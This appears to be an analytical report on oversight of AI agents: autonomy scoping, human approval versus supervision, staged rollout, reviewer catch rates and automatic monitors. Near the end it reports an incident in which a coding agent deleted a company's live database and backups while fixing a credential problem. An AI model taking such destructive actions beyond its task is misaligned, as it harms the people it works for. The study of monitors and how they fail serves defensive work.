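The *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* from Amazon Web Services helps organisations match security controls to an agent's autonomy. It sorts agents into four scopes, using a meeting scheduler as its example.

| Scope | What the scheduler does |
|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Looks up when people are free, but can't book anything |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Proposes a time, and sends invitations once a person approves |
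| 3. Supervised agency | Books a meeting without approval when a person asks for one |
| 4. Full agency | Notices in meeting notes that people agreed to meet again, and books it unprompted |

For each scope, AWS describes controls in six areas: the identities of users and agents, protection of data and memory, logging, controls on the agent and its model, limits on what the agent may do, and coordination of its tools and other systems. The controls become stricter as the scope rises. For example, a read-only account may be enough for the scheduler in scope 1, while higher scopes need credentials that the system issues only when they are needed.

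AWS sells computing services that many organisations use to run agents, so it benefits if customers believe they can run agents safely in every scope. AWS gives no measurements of how much its recommended controls reduce harm.

*Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) criticises the matrix's labels and its use of a single scale. Huang runs a company that works on AI agents, and wrote under his own name on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. He objects to the name "no agency" because a read-only agent still decides what to search for and how to combine the results, and can expose private data in the process. He also argues that a single scale mixes up what an agent can do with how independently it does it. For example, an agent that monitors millions of transactions by itself but can't change anything has no obvious place among the four scopes.

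Both objections are sound, and they matter most to an organisation with sensitive data, which might mistake "no agency" for "no risk". Huang instead proposes a grid, with one axis for whether the agent can read, write or do both, and the other for how independently it works.

Huang then multiplies the two ratings into a single score, which loses some of the benefit of separating them. Reading counts as 1, writing as 2 and both as 3, while independence also runs from 1 to 3. A fraud monitor that reads everything unsupervised scores 3 (1 × 3), and so does an agent that reads and writes but needs approval for each operation (3 × 1). Like NIST's overall impact level, the score doesn't show whether the main danger is to the data or to the operation. It also leaves out how sensitive the data is, which Huang lists as a separate factor. A read-only agent with moderate independence therefore scores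 2, in the band he calls acceptable for most uses, even if it reads medical records.

Neither scheme classifies an agent by whether outsiders can write what it reads. Under both, a scheduling agent that reads only its own company's calendar would get the same rating as one that reads invitations from strangers, although only the second is easy for an outsider to attack. An organisation could therefore use the Rule of Two to check a design for dangerous combinations and then use the AWS matrix as a list of controls to consider.

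### Harm within the agent's permissions

Suppose the shop adopts every limit described so far. Its refund agent opens one order at a time, pays only the original card, and holds a token that expires in ten minutes. It could still misread the returns policy and refund every customer whose parcel arrived a day late. It would be acting within its permissions, with no attacker involved. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Meta also says its rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

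Technical limits can still reduce a loss that builds up gradually. If the agent wrongly pays 40 refunds of £30 overnight, the shop loses £1,200. A nightly cap of £500 would prevent more than half of that, but once the agent reached the cap, customers with genuine claims would have to wait until morning. The shop can tolerate that delay, since its refund desk can stop for three days. A cap is less useful when a single permitted action can do serious harm. An agent that releases prescriptions must be able to release at least one, and one wrong prescription may injure a patient.

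Limits on reach therefore tend to work better against leaks than against bad decisions. An organisation can often withhold sensitive data from an agent without affecting its work, because most tasks need only a small part of the data available. But an agent that carries out a critical function needs the power to do so, and it can misuse that power. The prescription agent could work without a patient's address or payment history, but the hospital would still need some way to check whether its decisions were right.

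## The case for supervising agents and widening their autonomy with experience

An agent can make wrong decisions within its technical limits, and an organisation may not have enough staff to approve every decision. Supporters of the fourth view want a person on the loop, who watches the agent and steps in when something goes wrong. They would start with little autonomy and widen it as evidence accumulates that the agent does the work well.

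Two US officials disagreed about how closely people must supervise agents at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 (MeriTalk, 2026). Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies can keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He wants agents to do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said the human "has always to be in the loop".

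Rojas and Phogat may disagree less than it seems. Rojas also said he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges, and MeriTalk doesn't report whether Phogat meant that a person should approve each action or only be able to step in. But the staffing problem Rojas raised is hard to avoid. At 30 seconds each, approving 10,000 actions a day would take 83 hours, which is more than ten people's full-time work, and doubling the actions would double the reviewers needed.

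Few supporters would drop human approval altogether. Brian Meyer of the security company Axonius told MeriTalk that manually reviewing every action "will not scale", but he would still have a person approve sensitive ones. Axonius sells monitoring tools, so it benefits if agencies agree with him.

### How a person supervises an agent

Supervision starts with a log of every tool call. For the shop's refund agent, each entry would record the time, the order involved, the amount, the version of the model and the rule that allowed the action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to document what an agent may do and how well its controls work, and lists logs that nobody can alter among those controls. The entries should come from the payment system and the order database, not from the agent's own summary.

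The log should also show who or what approved an action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, found that under a setting called "Needs approval", Claude sometimes had a language model approve actions without telling the user.

Ordinary code can then compare the log with preset limits and alert a supervisor. The shop might set an alarm for more than 30 refunds in an hour, three refunds to one address in a week, or repeated attempts at a blocked action. Securities firms already work this way. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which covers algorithmic trading, requires alerts within five seconds of the event.

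When an alarm sounds, the supervisor needs several ways to stop the agent. She might cancel one refund, pause all pending refunds, or revoke the agent's credentials. These controls should act directly on the payment system, because an agent that is already misbehaving might ignore an instruction to stop. The trading regulation requires firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, but this doesn't reverse completed trades. Similarly, stopping the agent doesn't recover refunds the shop has already paid.

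Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause its own problems. If the agent has paid a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded, a clerk may pay it again. So the shop has to decide what state the system should stop in, and test that it does.

Some products make supervision difficult. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found five that users could not easily interrupt or steer during a task. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or notified users only when they had reached a usage limit.

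Alarms catch unusual behaviour, but a wrong refund can look normal, so the shop also needs to audit a random sample of completed cases. If it pays 1,000 refunds a week and 2% are wrong, a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of including at least one wrong refund (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). At two minutes each, auditing the sample takes three hours and 20 minutes, while approving all 1,000 would take more than 33 hours.

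Caps on spending and on the rate of actions limit the damage an agent can do before anyone notices a problem. Rollback, which restores the earlier state, repairs some of that damage afterwards and works best on records the organisation controls. Hsu and colleagues classify internal notes as reversible, messages to outsiders as hard to reverse, and wire transfers as irreversible.

### Whether a supervisor can act in time

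Supervision can prevent serious harm only if this condition holds:

**detection time + stopping time < time to serious or irreversible harm**

Safety engineers use similar conditions for machines. In cars, the "fault tolerant time interval" runs from a fault to the earliest dangerous event it could cause, and safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react within that interval (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). Industrial plants have a corresponding limit called the process safety time. A common rule of thumb is to respond in less than half that time, which leaves a margin for error (Dearden, *Specifying SIF Response Time*, 2022).

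In August 2012, a faulty software update at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million. Its systems had sent automated warning emails before the market opened, but the firm didn't act on them, Investment Executive reported. Knight's software was not an AI agent, but an organisation could respond just as slowly if its agent sends alarms to an inbox that nobody reads. Detection time has to include the time a person takes to notice and understand the alarm.

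A slow data-repair job can meet the condition. Suppose the shop has an agent correct misspelled customer addresses overnight and keeps a copy of every old address. A program checks the changes once an hour. If it finds a problem, a supervisor needs up to 20 minutes to respond, one minute to stop the agent and 30 minutes to restore the old addresses. The time to restore them counts because stopping the agent leaves the wrong addresses in place. The whole process takes at most 111 minutes.

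The errors do no serious harm until the warehouse prints its delivery labels at 6 a.m. The shop has nine hours to fix a mistake made at 9 p.m., but only half an hour to fix one made at 5.30 a.m. The agent therefore has to finish by about 4 a.m., or by 2 a.m. if the shop follows the engineers' rule of thumb. Even then, supervision works only for errors the hourly check can detect, and a genuine address that belongs to a different customer might pass.

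An outgoing payment fails the condition if the money leaves within seconds. The shop can change that by holding each refund for 30 minutes. If an alarm sounds within a minute, a clerk responds within another ten and cancellation takes one more, the clerk can stop the payment within 12 minutes. But a hold won't stop a wrong refund that sets off no alarm, because the shop will find it only in an audit, if at all.

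For small refunds, a cap can give the auditors enough time to catch errors before the losses become serious. Suppose the shop considers a loss of £5,000 serious and caps refunds at £200 an hour. Even if every refund were wrong, losing that much would take 25 hours, so a daily audit would be just fast enough and a weekly one far too slow. A cap can't help with a single £40,000 payment to a supplier. If the shop can't hold that payment and check it reliably, someone needs to approve the payment first.

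Supervision also protects sensitive data poorly, because nobody can recall an email once the agent has sent it. The organisation would have to hold outgoing messages or keep the data away from the agent.

For some critical work, no person can respond fast enough. Hsu and colleagues give the example of software that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, under preset rules. If it fails, the system itself has to move into a safe state that the bank has tested. They argue that this design may be safer than one that hands problems to a person who has stopped paying attention.

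### Widening autonomy in stages

An organisation can begin by running the agent in "shadow mode", in which its decisions have no effect and people do the real work. The organisation can then give the agent a small share of real cases, and later a larger one. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani recommends this kind of gradual increase. He asks how quickly people will know that an agent is wrong, how cleanly they can undo its work, and what would prove that the work is right.

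Osmani thinks autonomy should depend more on the quality of these checks than on the type of task. In his example, an agent can be given more autonomy over a change to payment software that has strong tests and is easy to reverse than over a documentation job with no reliable source to check against. The cyber security agencies would be more likely to forbid the payment work because of its criticality.

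The shop might use these stages for refunds under £50. It could define a serious error as paying the wrong person or disclosing another customer's data.

| Stage | What the agent does | When it moves up | When it moves back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Proposes a decision on every claim but can't pay | 300 checked cases without a serious error | Stays here until the shop fixes any serious error and restarts the count |
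| Small share | Settles 10% of claims | 1,000 checked cases without a serious error | Any serious error, or an alarm that nobody answers in time |
| Larger share | Settles half of claims | 3,000 checked cases without a serious error | The same, or more than 2% minor errors in a week |
| Full share | Settles all claims, with a 10% audit | – | The same |

The shop should set these criteria before it starts, because once clerks have moved to other work, a manager will find it easier to explain away an error than to bring them back.

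Shadow mode has its own limits. The clerks' decisions may be wrong too, so when the agent's decision differs from a clerk's, someone has to find out which was right. Shadow mode also doesn't show how customers will react to the agent, or whether some will learn to exploit it.

The decision to give an agent more autonomy should be based on correct results, not a high approval rate. *Hedwig* (2026), an experimental system for supervising coding agents, reduces check-ins when a user has approved nearly everything. In its tests, a simulated user with a 95% approval rate triggered this change, although signs of serious risk, such as changes to security-sensitive files, still required approval. A user who approves everything without looking would also get fewer check-ins.

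### How much a clean record proves

If the agent makes serious errors at a rate *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. This rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication, for series of more than 30 patients. Here is what it means for an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day:

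| Cases without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 10 days |
| About 1.1 million | 0.0003% | 1 a year |

The true error rate may be much lower than the bound, but 3,000 clean cases cover only three days of this agent's work. To rule out more than one error a year on average, the organisation would need about three years of clean records. Whether 3,000 cases are enough depends on the criticality of the function. They would be enough for a shop that could tolerate one wrong £30 refund a day, but not for a hospital, where one dangerous prescription a day would be unacceptable.

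The calculation counts only cases that someone has checked well enough to find an error if there was one. If the shop has paid 3,000 refunds and audited 300, *n* is 300. Customers will complain if a refund is too small, but few will report one that is too large. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before being reassured that they found none.

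The cases also have to be independent. If a faulty batch of kettles produces 200 nearly identical claims, the shop learns little more from them than it would from a few. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that correlated tests can give less confidence than the same number of independent ones.

### When the agent or its work changes

An agent's clean record comes from a particular model using particular tools on a particular mix of tasks. A new model may make different mistakes, and a new tool gives the agent new ways to cause harm. Hsu and colleagues would therefore treat at least part of the earlier evidence as void after such a change.

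The mix of tasks can change while the agent stays the same. Suppose 150 of the shop's 3,000 clean cases involved returns from abroad. For those returns alone, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/150, or 2%, which is 20 times the bound for all 3,000 cases. If the shop starts selling mainly to foreign customers, the record no longer supports an error rate below 0.1%.

Evidence gathered before a change in conditions can still be useful afterwards. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven through winter without a failure and now has to drive in summer. They assume an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and calculate the lowest confidence in the car's safety that is consistent with this and a few other assumptions. In their numerical example, 1,000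 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Beyond some point, extra winter driving adds almost nothing.

That example is also a fairly favorable case, since the car stays the same and the assessor has good reason to think the conditions are easier. The paper leaves software updates for future work. A shop that switches its refund agent to a new model has less reason to assume that the old record still applies.

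Supporters of gradual autonomy reply that staged rollout is designed for this uncertainty. After a change, the organisation can move the agent back to a small share of cases, where errors do little harm, and collect new evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version called "confidence bootstrapping", in which staged deployment limits the early risk while safe operation gradually strengthens the predictions. The shop can also run the new model in shadow mode on claims the old one is settling, and investigate any differences between their decisions. Supporters could add that human approval has the same problem, because reviewers who know the old model's typical mistakes may miss the new one's.

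This reply works well when changes are rare. In the shop's plan, with 1,000 claims a week and every case checked, the agent would need about two days in shadow mode, ten weeks at a 10% share and six weeks at a 50% share. If the shop changed the model every three months and restarted each time, the agent would never reach the last stage. The shop would have to keep each model longer, accept weaker evidence, or leave the agent at a lower stage.

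### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest published set of usage data on this question. It covers sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API.

Users of Claude Code gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is the work it does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

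Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic itself gives some of them. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some new users may not have changed the settings yet. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions. People who dislike the agent are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group probably contains a larger share of people who trusted it from the start.

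Interrupting an agent more often doesn't necessarily make it safer. In one study's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. The study doesn't show how many harmful actions users caught or missed.

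Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This suggests that an organisation could require approval for those few actions and supervise the rest. But nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents read and edit files many times for each change they release, so the irreversible share may be higher in other work. If the refund agent looks up nine records for every payment, for example, 10% of its actions are hard to undo.

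The tool-call figures are also uncertain. Claude itself classified the calls, often from limited context, and could not always distinguish real actions from tests. About 73% of calls appeared to involve a person in some way, but Anthropic found in manual checks that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so it treats such estimates as upper bounds. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, and outsiders can't check it.

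Anthropic also has a financial interest in the conclusion, since it earns more when customers use its agents more. It advises governments against requiring human approval of every action, because it thinks such rules would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. The usage data show that many programmers prefer to work without step-by-step approval, but the study doesn't compare how much harm occurs with and without it.

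A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), suggests that agents succeed more often when the person directing them knows the task. It covers about 400,000 sessions and also relies on Claude's classifications. There was firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 28–33% where the user seemed to have intermediate or greater expertise. By analogy, the shop should choose a supervisor who knows refunds well, even if she knows little about software.

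As Anthropic points out, programmers supervising an agent can also test and compare software before they release it, whereas in medicine, law or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. A programmer can let an agent work for half an hour and then run the tests, but the shop has no comparable test for whether a customer's kettle arrived broken.

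## Whether human reviewers catch agents' errors

The amount of harm that human approval prevents depends on the share of bad actions that reviewers catch. People who rely on approval expect that share to be high, or think good design can make it so, while those who prefer technical limits or supervision expect it to be low, at least when requests come often. Researchers began to measure it for agents in 2026, and most of the early results support the lower expectation.

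### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias, the over-trust that IMDA warns about, means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. Approval fatigue means losing attention after answering too many requests. Sending the shop's clerk fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but may not help if she trusts the agent too much.

Psychologists studied both problems in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of that research, Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. A clerk who approves refunds between phone calls is in that position.

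In 18 other experiments that compared designs automating more or less of the same task, more automation tended to go with better routine performance (an average rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match). It also tended to go with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). The trade-off was steeper in six experiments whose designs ranged from automating the analysis to automating the choice of action (0.68 and −0.90), though only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a breakdown.

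An agent that gathers the records and leaves the refund decision to the clerk stays on the safer side of that line, but one that gives her a finished proposal to approve crosses it. The older results don't fully apply here, however, because a breakdown is obvious, while a wrong refund looks like a right one. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex systems, which they consider essentially unpredictable.

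### What people miss when they check an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills oversee a coding agent on six short tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a "silent" error that the tests didn't reveal in the other two. Participants fixed the silent error in only 28 of 71 cases (39%), even though the researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

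The researchers traced how far each of the 71 cases got:

| Step | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Almost all the reviewers checked the agent's work, but many checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code for totaling a member's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this error, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The shop's clerk could make the same kind of mistake by carefully comparing the price with the order but not checking which card the money is going to.

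In 34 of the 43 cases where the error survived, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are would reveal little about whether they missed something. Skill was a better guide than confidence. Beginners fixed 17% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so 39% should not be read as a general catch rate.

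People do no better at catching errors when they have a full account of the agent's steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that browses the web and displays each step with screenshots. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm used it for several tasks. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Participants found the record of steps long and repetitive. In the later studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed "reasonable".

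### What an approval rate shows

The best-known figure on approval fatigue comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of the agent's permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users click through reflexively.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, though they may be. Anthropic thinks most prompts are probably safe and routine, and a careful reviewer would approve those too. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they are willing to object. But they may reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the rejection rate is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

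Measuring how often reviewers catch bad requests requires knowing which requests are bad, so Anthropic tested reviewers with planted commands. It had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

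The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but it could have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the moment at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

The 13.6% catch rate is probably too low for people doing their own jobs. The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study admitted to checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, because it published the number to explain why it was replacing most approvals with an automatic check. On the other hand, the commands were meant to be obvious, and a refund to a plausible but wrong card would be harder to spot. Even if people who cared about the outcome caught three times as many errors, they would miss more than half.

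### When the work outgrows the reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the code). In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed, with the help of AI. The company reached this goal in the tenth month. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

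| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, so people were still reviewing more changes than before. But the share that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed changes rose about ninefold.

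The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught errors in what people no longer looked at, or perhaps human reviews had never caught many errors that lead to reversals. He and colleagues point out that reversals don't capture all defects and incidents, or code that is hard to maintain, so the flat rate rules out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one. An approval without comment may also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, and it had no comparison group that kept full human review.

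It does show how an approval rule can weaken when reviewers have too much work. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval because people couldn't keep up. If the shop's agent triples the number of refund claims it can process, the shop will have to hire clerks, accept a queue, or decide which refunds no longer need a clerk's approval.

### Reviewing everything or only the riskiest actions

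Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. A clerk who reviews all of them and catches 70% of the harmful ones lets 3 through. Alternatively, a program could pick out the 50 riskiest actions and the clerk could review only those. If those 50 include 8 of the 10 harmful actions and the clerk catches 90% of the 8, she catches 7.2 on average and 2.8 get through.

A clerk might well catch more errors if she reviews fewer actions, because she has more time for each. In 100 minutes, she can spend six seconds on each of 1,000 actions or two minutes on each of 50.

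Selective review catches the share of harmful actions in the selection multiplied by the reviewer's catch rate on it. In this example it beats full review if that share times 0.9 is more than 0.7, which means the selection has to contain at least 78% of the harmful actions. At 7 out of 10, selective review is already worse:

| Design | Actions reviewed | Harmful actions among them | Catch rate | Harmful actions that get through |
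|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,000 | 10 | 70% | 3.0 |
| Selection that finds 8 in 10 | 50 | 8 | 90% | 2.8 |
| Selection that finds 7 in 10 | 50 | 7 | 90% | 3.7 |

Real filters can reach 78%, but not by a safe margin. In the privacy experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the detector found about 83% of sensitive messages. Anthropic tested a fast filter for Claude Code that flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. At those rates, the clerk would review about 93 of 1,000 actions, including 9.3 of the 10 harmful ones. If the clerk caught 90% of those, only 1.6 of the 10 would get through. But Anthropic tested the filter on just 52 dangerous actions, all of which an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. The sample excluded harmful actions that nobody noticed, and a filter may be worse at finding those.

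How much review is needed also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 1,000 cases a day, the difference is 96 reviews a day. A likely reason is that the second system's mistakes were easier to pick out in advance, which an accuracy score doesn't show.

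The assumption that a clerk catches 90% of harmful actions is less certain than the assumption about the filter. If she catches the same share however many actions she reviews, selective review saves time but can't stop more harmful actions than full review. If she performs like Anthropic's testers, catching 17% when she is fresh and 5% when she is tired, selective review does much better than full review. But even with 8 of the 10 harmful actions in the selection, she would stop only about 1.4 of them, so the shop would need a different safeguard however it organises the reviewing.

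The example also treats all harmful actions as equally bad. The two harmful actions the filter doesn't select get no review, and they could be the most expensive. A dishonest customer who works out that the filter selects refunds above £200 will ask for £195. The shop should therefore also check a random sample of the actions the filter didn't select. This is also the only way to find out what share of the harmful actions the filter catches.

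### Designs that might raise the catch rate

The best evidence is for a second check by a separate program. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 commands that its testers saw. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so for commands this obvious, adding an ordinary reviewer to the program would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%.

The program did less well on real cases. An earlier version missed 17% of the 52 dangerous actions from Anthropic's own sessions, though with so few cases the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the program detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who wrote "clean up the PR" hadn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

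The program sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, and it performed worse when Anthropic included them. A persuasive explanation might mislead the clerk in the same way. The shop could show her the order record before the agent's reasons, though nobody seems to have tested this with people.

Automatic checkers differ a good deal. *ReplayRCA* (2026) compared five models as supervisors of other agents over 87 runs. The two that prevented the most damage, after accounting for the disruption caused by interruptions, also reasoned longest at each checkpoint. One of the others, GPT-6 Luna, raised a false alarm in 8 of the 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway. False alarms did little harm in that test, but in the shop each one would delay an honest customer's refund.

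Presenting an agent's work better seems to make review faster but not more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary. People found the most errors with one that spelled out the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. The researchers then built a display around the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that no review of finished output is reliable enough, and that people need to assess an agent's actions while it is working.

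Planting test errors is the most practical way for an organisation to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. For example, a shop could occasionally add a fake incorrect refund to the queue a clerk reviews, set up so that no money is paid if she approves it. If she catches 40 out of 50, her true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%.

It is less clear whether planted errors also keep reviewers alert. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence for planting errors often, because the second figure comes from six people and, over the whole experiment, participants did about equally well before and after seeing a visible failure (39% and 40%). Feedback looks more promising. After the researchers showed participants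 their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of the increase.

The evidence on time limits is indirect, because no experiment here compared reviewers who had a limit with reviewers who didn't. The drop after 50 prompts in Anthropic's experiment is a reason to give reviewers short shifts. A deadline for each decision would probably do harm, since Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of that gap is the time it takes to fix an error.

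### Whether weak oversight is worse than none

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. People often can't do the checking these rules require, and the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm. He wanted agencies to show first that an algorithm was suitable for the job, and then to produce evidence that their proposed oversight would work.

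The same thing could happen in the shop. Suppose the manager won't let the agent handle refunds of around £1,000, then changes her mind because a clerk will approve each one. If the agent processes 100 of these a month and gets 2% wrong, the wrong refunds come to £2,000 a month. A clerk who catches 13.6% of them reduces that to £1,728. The approval rule leaves the shop worse off, because without it the agent wouldn't have been handling those refunds.

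Defenders of oversight can answer that this is an argument against untested reviewers. If the shop is going to use the agent anyway, a clerk who catches 39% of its errors is better than no clerk. Customers also have someone with the authority to correct a mistake. A legal duty to appoint competent overseers, like the one in the EU's AI Act, gives regulators a requirement they can enforce.

That answer is right about agents already in use, but it doesn't address the manager's decision. Neither of the Act's articles on oversight sets a minimum catch rate, so an organisation could appoint a trained and authorised reviewer who misses most errors. The manager should first ask whether the shop could tolerate the agent's mistakes if nobody caught them. If it couldn't, she should rely on the clerk only for the share of errors that the clerk catches in tests.

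### What would settle the question

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises most controlled studies of oversight for using artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A better experiment would test people doing their own jobs, with errors planted about as rarely as real ones occur. The organisation would randomly assign reviewers to review every action, only the actions a filter selects, or actions that have already been through an automatic check. The experiment would run for months, so that fatigue and trust could build up, and would measure missed errors, wrongly rejected actions and staff time. The planted errors should include data leaks, because experiments so far have mostly involved faulty code and dangerous commands.

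The shop couldn't run this experiment by itself. It would need about 290 planted errors in each group to reliably distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 80%. At one planted error for every 50 requests, that is 14,500 requests per group, and the shop's clerk sees about 50 requests a week. A large bank or a software vendor could collect that many within weeks.

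## Whether technical limits hold in practice

If reviewers miss many of an agent's errors, an organisation has to rely more on technical limits on what the agent can do, and those can fail too. A limit that was never set has to be noticed and added, one that was set too loosely has to be tightened, and one that was set properly but didn't hold needs a second limit to back it up.

Several incidents from 2026 show how technical limits fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Companies rarely publish anything when a permission restriction stops an agent and work carries on, so the public record consists almost entirely of failures.

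### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held both the live data and its backups.

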